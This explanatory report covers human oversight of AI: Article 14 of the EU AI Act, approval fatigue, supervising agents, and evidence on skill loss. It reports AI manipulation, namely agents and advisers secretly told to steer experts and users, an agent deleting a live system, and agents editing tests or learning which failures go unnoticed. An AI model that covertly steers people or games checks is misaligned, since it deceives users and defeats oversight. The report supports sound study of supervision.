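A bank reviewing a business loan could have an AI find similar past loans, check the application for contradictions and watch the company's accounts after the loan is made. A loan officer would visit the company, judge its plans and decide how much risk the bank should take.

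The framework helps people notice parts of a job that nobody has assigned. It draws on research from several fields, but Gonzalez and colleagues did not test it as a whole. A general list of strengths can also go out of date as AI improves. An organisation can do better by making a separate four-way count for each part of the task. It may find, for example, that the loan officer is worse than the AI at judging plans but better at spotting contradictions.

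Xu and colleagues tested one way of splitting questions between people and AI. GPT-5-mini broke each low-confidence question into about nine parts and answered them, and people answered the parts where its confidence was below 80%. The AI then combined the parts into a final answer. Compared with people working unaided, this method raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on long texts, 18 on very hard academic questions and 10 on factual questions that needed a search, but lowered it by 42 on graduate-level science. These figures rest on small numbers of questions.

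The 25-point gain on long texts is weak evidence about teamwork, because people received only 0.5% of the parts and the AI, which was better at the task, handled the rest. On the factual questions, people received almost half the parts, so the 10-point gain there is better evidence for splitting work between people and AI.

Splitting the task into parts did not improve the detection of deception, because the AI split up the wrong question. Given a conversation about gardening, it might produce several questions about gardening and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. People then answered their parts without considering what the researchers wanted to know. Someone should therefore make sure, before the work starts, that the list of parts still includes the original question.

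### Reasons to keep a person anyway

If an AI is more accurate alone, involving a person needs a reason other than accuracy. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why a human should take part at all when always following the AI would be best, and allows that there may be ethical and legal reasons.

Accountability is one reason to involve people in decisions. An AI can apply rules consistently and record what it did, but Gonzalez and colleagues point out that it cannot bear responsibility for harm. They conclude that people should approve consequential decisions. For example, a patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis can demand an explanation from the doctor, who can lose their licence.

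People also need a way to appeal an AI's decisions. An applicant who is refused a loan by an AI may know that the bank's records confuse them with someone else. A person with the authority to change the decision can hear this and correct the mistake. Appeals can also improve accuracy, because they bring reviewers cases where the applicant can provide information that the AI lacked. But they don't help applicants who don't know they can appeal or don't have the time.

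Some decisions have no agreed right answer. An algorithm can estimate the chance that a defendant will miss court, but its accuracy doesn't determine how high that chance must be to justify jailing someone who has not been convicted. Someone has to make that choice and be accountable for it, and many people would object to leaving it to an AI, however accurate its predictions.

Critics reply that a person who can't detect the AI's errors only appears to be a safeguard. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, one expert complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea". *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* argues that better AI is harder to supervise, because people trust an accurate system more and so notice fewer of its failures. The heart-sound experiment, in which few physicians remarked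 on their AI's decline, supports this worry.

A heavy workload can make this safeguard even less effective. Someone who has to approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and less if they take breaks. If the AI is wrong once in 200 cases, they will see about two errors a day. They will probably approve both and be blamed for them.

This reply is convincing against using routine approval to catch errors, but much weaker against the other reasons for keeping people involved. Someone who hears appeals gets new evidence and doesn't have to find the errors unaided. Officials can set the rule for how much risk justifies detention openly and for all cases at once. Accountability can also rest with whoever chose the AI, tested it and decided which cases it would handle, and that person is better placed to prevent errors than an employee clicking "approve". An organisation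 that relies on approval to catch errors should slip in cases with known mistakes and measure how many its reviewers find.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union has made human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems used in hiring, education, credit and policing. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to

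- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely by physical features such as their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have verified it separately. National or EU law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, although a false match in those fields can be especially harmful.

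Outside that rule, Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output. Oversight has to match the risk, the system's autonomy and how an organisation uses it, so a deferral rule with monitoring could in principle comply. *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that Article 26 separately requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

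These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already subject to EU safety rules. The National Law Review lists medical devices among those products. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were running late.

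The delay gives organisations time to find out whether their overseers can do what the law requires. Article 14 requires that people be able to detect faults and stay aware of automation bias, but it sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. An employer could train its staff about automation bias, install a stop button and still have reviewers who miss nearly every mistake.

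## Supervising an agent and knowing when to interrupt

A stop button is useful only if the supervisor knows when to press it, and the right moment is harder to judge with an agent than with an AI that gives one answer. An agent moving a shop's customer records to a new system may read files, write programs, copy tables and send emails for an hour before reporting that it has finished. A mistake in one step can cause errors in later steps, and people who watch a long run of correct steps tend to stop paying attention.

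### How errors add up over many steps

Suppose the move takes 200 steps, and the agent has a 0.5% chance of making a serious error at each one. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%

The same agent would make a serious error in about 10% of 20-step tasks and 92% of 500-step tasks. Its error rate would have to fall to about one serious error in 3,900 steps to bring the risk over 200 steps down to 5%.

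Real agents sometimes correct their own mistakes, which lowers the risk. Their errors may also cluster in difficult tasks, in which case fewer than 63% of tasks would contain a serious error, but some would contain several.

An error at one step can also carry through to later ones. Suppose that at step 30 the agent reads 04/07 as 4 July when the shop meant 7 April. Even if it carries out the other 170 steps perfectly, the dates will still be wrong. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes how a user's goal and an agent's work can diverge in this way. Because agents act fast and across many systems, a small mistake can do a lot of damage before anyone sees it.

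### Approving every step or only the irreversible ones

Approving all 200 steps, at ten seconds each, would take the user 33 minutes. The user could instead let the agent work until it is about to do something irreversible, and spend the 33 minutes testing the work then. In the example, the irreversible steps are the last two, emailing the customers and deleting the old records.

| | Share of serious errors caught | Chance that at least one gets through |
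|---|---|---|
| No supervision | 0% | 63% |
| Ten seconds on every step | 30% | 50% |
| One long test before the last two steps | 80% | 18% |

The catch rates are invented, and the long test does better only because its rate is higher. There is reason to expect a higher rate, though, because the date mistake is almost impossible to see in any single command, while anyone who compares 50 old records with the new ones will probably notice it.

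The long test has to cover all the work so far. A user who checks only the command to delete the old records covers a 0.5% risk of error and ignores a risk of over 60% that something went wrong earlier. Late testing also wastes work, because an error at step 30 may force the agent to redo 170 steps. Saving a copy and running a quick test every 50 steps limits that loss.

Irreversible steps seem to be rare. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's own model, Claude, judged that 0.8% of nearly a million agent actions appeared to be irreversible. The share will be much higher for an agent whose job is to send emails.

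Approving steps one by one can also give a false sense of control. Tech Policy Press' *When AI agents fail people ask the wrong question about why* discusses an agent that caused a thirteen-hour outage by deleting and recreating a live computer system to fix a specific problem. The article points out that a record might show 47 approvals without showing where the steps were leading.

### Approval fatigue

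Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines approval fatigue as the point at which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Claude Code, the company's programming agent, used to ask permission before running commands or changing files. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. On most plans the agent now works without asking each time, and the company reports that this matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested.

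The 97% approval rate is not strong evidence of fatigue. If only one step in 200 is seriously wrong, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.5% of steps. A better test of attention would be to plant requests that users should refuse, like the known mistakes suggested earlier for reviewers. Anthropic also gains commercially when its agents run for longer.

Giving people more to read does not ensure that they catch an agent's errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three user studies of how people verify an agent's work. People who saw a long list of the agent's steps, with summaries in between, missed small errors that had large effects. Designs that drew attention to the steps gave people useful context, but could also make them feel justified in relying on the agent too much.

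### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's study of autonomy, published in February 2026, used records from Claude Code and from other companies' agents that run on Claude. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

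Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but part of the rise in interruptions follows from the drop in approvals, because people who have switched off approval requests can stop a bad step only by interrupting. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. The study did not measure how many errors people missed, so it cannot show that the experienced users supervised better.

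People most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude Code also stopped itself, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to collect diagnostic information such as test results (21%). On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. These pauses are useful, but users can't depend on them, because an agent that misreads a date without detecting the error won't stop to ask about it.

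Long stretches of unsupervised work were unusual at the time, with half of all turns lasting less than about 45 seconds. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions therefore don't necessarily mean worse work, at least when the agent is improving.

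Among the other companies' agents, a person seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, since Claude sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none. Nearly half of these actions were in software engineering, where a user can often run the result to see if it works. Users may find it harder to relax their supervision in law or medicine.

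### What expertise adds

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. On average, people made about 70% of decisions on what to do and 20% of decisions on how to do it.

Claude rated how well each user seemed to understand the task, not how well they could program. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they know exactly which rules the program must enforce and notice the month-end case it gets wrong.

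| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions per instruction | 5 | 12 |
| Words the agent produced per instruction | 600 | 3,200 |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% |

Across all sessions, novices reached verified success, meaning success backed by firm evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for everyone from intermediate level upwards. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices abandoned it without having produced any code, compared with 5% to 7% of other users. Most of the benefit came from reaching an intermediate level, so a supervisor seems to need a working grasp of the subject rather than mastery. People outside software jobs did nearly as well as those in them, reaching verified success in 26% of sessions compared with 30%.

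The comparison accounts for the type and value of the work, but Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a session that went well for other reasons could make its user look more expert.

A smaller study shows why success rates aren't enough. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while they used the same agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Participants who delegated more work to the agent completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and finished less of the test as a result. In Claude Code, by contrast, experts set off longer chains of action. Both findings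 could hold, since someone can give an agent a long job and still inspect its work closely, but 20 people on a single test are too few to settle the question.

### How often the stakes are high

In 2026, Anthropic announced that it had let three outside groups each study data from about 250,000 conversations. The groups chose their own questions and received only summary figures, not the conversations. Researchers at Oxford were studying how people feel while using Claude, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, was estimating how much time Claude Code saves. Both had only early results at the time.

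In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, the Stanford group (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) classified 44% of people's tasks as consequential, meaning that they affected outsiders, were hard to undo or could cause large losses. Another 12% were high-stakes, with severe consequences if something went wrong. Anthropic reported the combined 56% in its announcement as "over half of Claude conversations", which is too high. The share of all conversations is about 37%, because 34% of them contained no task to classify.

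People were more careful when more depended on the result. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for the least serious tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones, and the share of people who used the output unchanged fell from 21% to 13%. But people did not break high-stakes tasks into smaller pieces any more than they did tasks that were consequential but not high-stakes. In 72% of conversations, the person led and the AI assisted.

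The sample consisted of ordinary chatbot conversations and excluded Claude Code and Anthropic's other agents. The study therefore shows that people bring serious work to AI, but it doesn't show whether they let agents do that work unsupervised. The labels are also uncertain, because Claude assigned them using instructions that the researchers had refined for each label until the results matched human judgments on just ten conversations from another dataset.

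The Stanford group also looked for friction, such as misunderstandings and errors, and found it in about half the conversations. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* attributes 42% of this friction to compounding failures, in which a vague request led the AI to misunderstand the goal and then make further mistakes. In a chat, the user usually sees the misunderstanding in the next reply, but an agent may take a hundred more steps before the user notices.

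### Whose judgment the work reflects

Many of an agent's choices are judgment calls between defensible methods rather than errors. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) tested in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* whether experts still make these choices when they work with an agent.

In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), fifty professional analysts who practise causal inference (working out what causes what from data) used Claude Code to evaluate an advice programme for members of a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much the programme raised productivity and recommend whether to extend it to all farms or end it. They faced four decisions about the analysis, including whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and whether to compare the farms' productivity levels or the changes in their productivity.

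A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour in each of the four decisions and in the final recommendation, but the analysts did not know this. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for its option, without falsifying data, and to switch if the data clearly supported the other option, as the German site KIberblick reports in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

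On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Even analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed than if it agreed. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 also reports, in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI made no reliable difference, though a sample of 50 could easily be too small to detect one.

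The agent's preference on the final recommendation moved the analysts' recommendations by 17 points, which could be chance. But the preferences assigned to it on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. So the agent may have influenced the final recommendation mainly through the earlier decisions. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and with only 50 recommendations it may overstate the effect.

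Afterwards, more than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and 15% mentioned the agent. KIberblick's title claims that the experts followed the agent without noticing, but these figures don't establish that. People who adopt a colleague's good argument often repeat it without saying where it came from, and Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. The small share who mentioned the agent matters more for readers of the finished report, who wouldn't know how much of it the agent had decided.

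#### What the agent gave in return

Working without the agent was much worse in other respects. 凤凰网 reports these figures from the study:

| | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses with a serious error of method or coding | 55% | 6% |
| Median time | 90 minutes | 65 minutes |

All 50 analysts in the trial had the agent, so working without it was not randomly assigned. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences between the analysts. Even so, a manager who banned agents to protect independent judgment would probably get more faulty analyses.

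The analysts also weren't overrelying on the agent in the usual sense, because neither option was wrong. Following the agent may do no harm in a single analysis, but the danger grows when many teams use the same model. If it always uses yield per hectare, a dozen teams may reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. The researchers warn of this kind of false consensus, including in research on whether AI is safe.

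#### Limits and remedies

The trial used one task of about an hour on an invented case. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, according to KIberblick. The biggest limit is that the agent had instructions to argue for one side. An ordinary agent might set out both options, and people might then follow it less.

Agents have leanings of their own. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) studied 12 agent models that searched for items on a user's behalf and found that an item's source affected whether they chose it. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), some agents analysed the same election data differently depending on which country it supposedly came from. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs and got different, often opposite, conclusions from the same data, which shows how much conclusions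 can depend on the choice of method.

An AI with a hidden preference can also do harm. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about money or emotional problems. Advisers secretly instructed to promote a worse option shifted people's preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in the financial cases. More than three quarters of the people who used these advisers still called them helpful.

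Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents should present the strongest case for both sides, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. The trial tested neither remedy, and its results give some reason to doubt the second, since analysts who had already taken a side often gave it up.

Agents also make it practical to run every version of the analysis, which is a more thorough remedy. Four decisions with two options each give 16 analyses. An analyst would need days to do them by hand, but an agent might finish them in minutes. If all 16 support extending the programme, the agent's choices didn't affect the conclusion. If nine do and seven don't, the analyst should report the split and explain which decision matters most.

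### The case that agents weaken their own supervisors

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the way companies build agents makes good supervision nearly impossible. The user has to pursue their own goal, approve actions, judge their safety and foresee their consequences, all at the same time. The agent produces plans, reasoning and records faster than anyone can read them. It interrupts the user when it needs something, rather than when the user is ready to understand what is going on.

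Mitchell and colleagues connect this to what Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises and the less they know about the current state of the work, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. They can lose track of the work within an afternoon, and may also lose skill over the years.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired user approves a plan because its summary sounds confident. The developer counts the approval as a success and trains the next version to get more approvals. That version produces smoother summaries, which users approve with even less thought. An agent might also learn which failures people rarely notice.

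The paper proposes changes for designers and for the organisations that use agents:

- Ask users to record their own view before they see the agent's, and ask at important moments what evidence would change their mind.
- Let the agent finish a logical unit of work, then show all its changes together.
- Have software check whatever needs no judgment, so that people see only the decisions that do.
- Plant known errors to test whether supervisors catch them, and give supervisors a break or retraining when they miss too many.
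- Compare the agent's summary of its work with the raw record of what it did.
- Schedule breaks and rotations, and don't let anyone supervise work if they benefit from approving it.

Mitchell and colleagues base this argument on earlier research. They ran no new experiment and have not tested the whole package of measures. They acknowledge that timing how long employees spend on each approval is a form of surveillance, and that employers could misuse the data. Some of the measures are forms of cognitive forcing, which users may dislike.

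Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something to read, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. The second is that better explanations and records will be enough. They agree that these help, but not if the reader is exhausted. The third is that well-trained agents will not need supervision. They respond that nobody has yet shown this, and that training on users' approval could make the problem worse.

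Anthropic is more optimistic about experienced users than Mitchell and colleagues are, but both think approving every action is a poor way to supervise an agent. They disagree about whether users who stop approving each action still watch effectively. Interruption rates can't settle this, but a test with errors planted in the agent's work could. If experienced users caught 15 of 20 planted errors, the result would support Anthropic's view, while catching only three would support Mitchell and colleagues.

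### A procedure for supervising a task

Passi and Singh distinguish between checking an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it as it happens, and steering it. All three are easier if the user prepares before the agent starts.

1. Agree the goal and the limits. Write down what counts as finished, which files and accounts the agent may use, how much it may spend, and what it must never do. Where possible, enforce the limits through permissions, because an agent can misread an instruction but cannot delete a file it has no access to.
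2. Read the plan. Look for the assumptions that everything else depends on, such as the date format, and for choices between defensible options. Make those choices yourself, or ask for both versions.
3. Set stopping points before every irreversible step and after each natural stage of the work. Save a copy at each one.
4. Decide in advance which warning signs will make you interrupt. Good ones are that the agent opens files outside the agreed area, tries the same repair for the third time, changes a test instead of fixing what the test found, asks for wider permissions or departs from the plan without explanation.
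5. Test the result independently. Count the records in both systems, compare a random sample and try a few awkward cases. The agent's own report that everything worked is not a test.

Scientists seem to want much the same things. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, which reports on interviews with 17 of them, explains that someone who hands a data analysis to an agent needs to know which methods the agent used, which files it opened and whether others can reproduce the results.

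#### When to interrupt

An interruption is worthwhile if

chance that the agent is off course × loss from letting it continue > cost of the interruption

The earlier calculation for checks also applies to work in progress. Suppose a pause takes three minutes, and letting a mistaken agent carry on would waste 40. The user should then interrupt whenever the chance of a mistake is above 3/40, or 7.5%. At that threshold, the user will find nothing wrong in about 12 of every 13 interruptions, but they are still worth making. If the next step could destroy a week's work (2,400 minutes), the threshold drops to about one in 800, so it is worth pausing the agent before an irreversible step even when nothing looks suspicious.

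After interrupting, the user has four options:

| Response | When it fits | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | A step is puzzling but may be right | The explanation may sound good and be wrong, so check it against the record of actions |
| Correct | The agent lacks a fact or misunderstood an instruction, and little work depends on it | Earlier steps may contain the same mistake |
| Roll back | Later work rests on the error | Restoring a copy does not recall an email or reverse a payment |
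| Take over | The agent repeats the error after a correction, or the next step needs human judgment | The user may not know the current state of the work |

It is usually best to start with a neutrally worded question, since an agent may abandon a sound approach if the user sounds displeased. But if the agent is damaging something, the user should stop it first and ask afterwards. With the misread dates, correcting the agent at step 35 may be enough. At step 150 it is safer to return to the last good copy, state the right date format and let the agent redo the work, because patching the errors one by one can miss some.

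Taking over is the hardest option for someone who has not been following the work. They can prepare by having the agent keep a short log of what it has finished, what it has changed and what remains, and by checking that log against the files at each stopping point.

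## Training the skills and keeping them

Taking over from an AI, checking its answers and deciding when to overrule it are skills that people can learn and lose. The studies described so far suggest that five skills matter, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Skill | Evidence that it helps | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the subject | Novices reached verified success in 15% of Claude Code sessions, other users in 28% to 33% | Claude judged both the expertise and the success |
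| Judging one's own accuracy | Radiologists with a more accurate idea of their own ability gained more from AI | It is only a correlation |
| Knowing where the AI fails | People who learned an AI's weaknesses did better with it, in experiments described below | The experiments were short, and one found no effect |
| Checking | When the AI was wrong, people with links to sources were right 32% of the time, compared with 22% for people with only the answer | The experiment supplied the links, so it tested an aid rather than a skill |
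| Clear instruction | Workers failed to get answers that GPT-4o knew because they left out a number or asked a different question | The study did not test whether training would help |

### Working with AI as a skill of its own

Some people may be better at working with AI than others. Riedl and Weidmann used the ChatBench data to test whether this skill is separate from the ability to solve problems alone. The 667 participants each answered at least three questions alone and then nine with either GPT-4o or Llama.

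Raw scores would not settle the matter, because people got different questions and three answers reveal little about anyone. Riedl and Weidmann therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty together:

log-odds of a right answer = ability − difficulty

The log-odds convert to probabilities as before, so someone whose ability is 0.85 above a question's difficulty has a 70% chance of getting it right. The model estimates two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI. It also pulls extreme estimates towards the average, so someone who gets three out of three right is not assumed to be infallible.

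A model that gave each person a single ability was clearly worse at predicting held-back answers than one with separate abilities for working alone and working with AI. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34, but it was 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone. The higher figure is the safer guide because these people's solo ability was easier to measure. Even at 0.64, solo ability accounts for only about 40% of the differences in how well people do with AI.

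AI also narrowed the gap between people. Riedl and Weidmann report that variance fell by 59%. Because variance squares the differences, this is a fall of about 35% in standard deviation. The gap narrowed partly because the strongest people had little room to improve on these questions.

People who were good at working with AI gained somewhat more on questions the AI could answer well. This suggests that the skill may lie more in getting good answers from the AI than in correcting its mistakes.

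#### Taking the AI's perspective

Riedl and Weidmann looked for an explanation in theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows and wants. They used language models to score each user's messages for signs that the user was considering what information the AI had. A message such as "You can't see the diagram, so I'll describe it" would presumably score well. People with higher scores did better with the AI, but any advantage they had when they worked alone was small enough to be chance. They also got better replies from the AI, while people with high solo ability did not.

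Perspective-taking correlated modestly (0.22) with the part of collaborative skill that is unrelated to solo ability, so it accounts for about 5% of the differences between people in that part. The scores are also uncertain. When people rated a sample of 120 conversations, they agreed so little that a single rater's reliability was 0.13, where 1 would be perfect.

Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that this evidence doesn't prove that taking the AI's perspective causes better results. They didn't train anyone, and they scored perspective-taking from the messages that users sent to the AI. Someone who writes a complete, precise question may get a good reply without thinking about what the AI knows.

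The same person got better replies on questions where their messages showed more perspective-taking than usual. This counts against experience with AI as an alternative explanation, because a person's experience is fixed across questions. But people may also write more thoughtfully about questions they already half understand, which could explain the better replies. Testing whether perspective-taking itself helps would require teaching it to a random half of a group and seeing whether that half did better with AI.

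### Teaching people where an AI fails

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) taught people about an AI's strengths and weaknesses before they worked with it. The task was to decide whether blurred photographs of roads contained a traffic light. The researchers first collected answers from 25 people working with and without the AI. A program then searched for types of photograph where people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each type in words, such as uncongested highways at night.

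Each lesson covered one type. Learners judged a picture, saw the AI's answer and found out who was right. They then read the rule for that type, saw how accurate people and the AI were on it, and could look through more examples. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues also tried on-screen recommendations to use or ignore the AI's answer. A second experiment used exam questions, with answers from GPT-3.5. Each group in the traffic-light experiment had about 50 people. These are the shares of right answers:

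| Group | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, after practice and feedback without rules | 80.4% | – |
| People with AI and recommendations, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI and recommendations, after lessons | 79.9% | 73.7% |

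On the traffic-light task, the lessons raised accuracy by a statistically significant 5.4 points. The taught group also scored higher than people alone or the AI alone, though the researchers did not test that difference. The 5.4-point gain is over people who already had some information about the AI's weaknesses, because everyone, with or without lessons, had read a card showing that the AI was right on 90% of pictures with more than five traffic lights and 62% of those with one to four.

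Mozannar and colleagues conclude that the lessons did more than make people familiar with the task, because practice and feedback without the rules brought no significant gain. But the two kinds of training differed by only 2.2 points, which could easily be chance, so practice with feedback may account for much of the benefit.

The lessons had no effect on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's explanations often admitted uncertainty already, and that the AI was too far ahead of the people for the lessons to help, since knowing that an AI is weak at a subject is of little use to someone who is even weaker at it.

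People also find it hard to work out an AI's weaknesses from examples alone. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, participants wrote their own descriptions of where the AI failed. Only half of them described the failures correctly, and that half did better at the task.

Warning people about a single weakness in an AI can also help. *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people had to keep a changing system under control with an AI's help. People who knew of a specific weakness in the AI outperformed people who did not, particularly when the AI made mistakes. The warning did not make people more suspicious of the AI in general, since the two groups trusted it about equally once they had used it.

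An organisation can build similar lessons from its four-way count. It could pick the five to ten types of case in which staff most often follow the AI when it is wrong or overrule it when it is right, and have each person work through an example of each type. Staff need to see the right answer to every example, and the organisation will need to revise the lessons after each update of the AI.

### What AI-literacy courses have achieved

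General AI literacy courses cover more topics. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) describes two of the frameworks behind them. Long and Magerko's 2020 framework defines AI literacy as the ability to understand how AI works, evaluate it critically, and communicate and collaborate with it. A 2021 framework has four parts: knowing and understanding AI, using and applying it, evaluating and creating it, and ethical issues.

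These courses have produced mixed results. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025), trainees did better on quizzes after each unit, but their scores on two AI-literacy tests did not rise significantly. The first group had only 13 trainees, which may have been too few to detect a real gain. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who learned by playing the part of a language model scored 55.2 on an AI-literacy scale, compared with 51.4 for a control group. The largest gain was in understanding data. They scored no better on ethics or on persuasion by AI, even though the study was about persuasion.

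A higher test score also doesn't show that someone makes better decisions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which wrong advice from an AI still misled physicians who had trained in AI literacy. A course is therefore not a reliable safeguard, but it may still have helped, since untrained physicians might have done worse.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, point out that the evidence for training teachers comes largely from self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews. Their online course taught 87 university educators about AI's abilities and limits, how to write instructions for it and how to evaluate its output. The educators then built chatbots for their own work. To study behaviour directly, the researchers examined 214 of these chatbots and more than 17,000 messages. They found that the educators' tests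 did not match how people later used the chatbots. For example, a teacher might test a chatbot with complete, polite questions and never find out how it responds to "help due tonight". The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the course helped.

Both the frameworks and the experiments support teaching people to evaluate AI. But the lessons that improved decisions were much narrower, each covering one AI on one task, with examples and right answers. The four-part framework also has no heading for judging one's own accuracy, and the law-school experiment suggested that familiarity with AI does not guarantee this skill.

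Ethics and general knowledge of AI are still worth teaching. Someone deciding whether to upload a patient's records needs to know about privacy, which a lesson on error rates won't cover. But an employer that wants fewer mistakes should test whether the course improves its own staff's decisions, ideally by training a random half of the staff first and comparing them with the rest.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

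Even well-trained people lose their skills if they stop practising. Mitchell and colleagues took this irony from Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) traced it to how designers divide work between people and machines.

Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not automate. If a plant has 20 faults a year and the automation handles 95% of them, the operator handles one a year, probably the most unusual one.

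Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because they give operators the fewest chances to practise. She also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated plant rely on skills they learned while running it by hand, experience their successors will not have.

Endsley later described a related "automation conundrum", in which operators become less aware of critical information and less able to take over as automation becomes more extensive and reliable. Operators can regain awareness in minutes by reading a good log, but they need practice to rebuild a lost skill.

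People can also lose skills gradually through sensible choices. *AI as Teammate* (2026) notes that in medical training, handing a single task to an AI may be reasonable and efficient, but doing so repeatedly weakens the skill.

### The colonoscopy studies

The most discussed evidence that AI weakens professionals' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that experienced doctors did without AI, before and after their hospitals began using AI that points out possible growths. The share fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

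*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections. The patients examined before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The researchers did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths. Only 19 doctors took part. Neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly. That is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill, though a study this size could have missed a modest fall.

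*Brainrot* (2026) mentions that colonoscopies were randomly assigned to use AI or not. But patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after AI was introduced, so the randomization does not make the before-and-after comparison reliable. According to Medical Economics, the JAMA essay by Emanuel and his co-authors treats the loss of skill as already documented, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from one before-and-after study.

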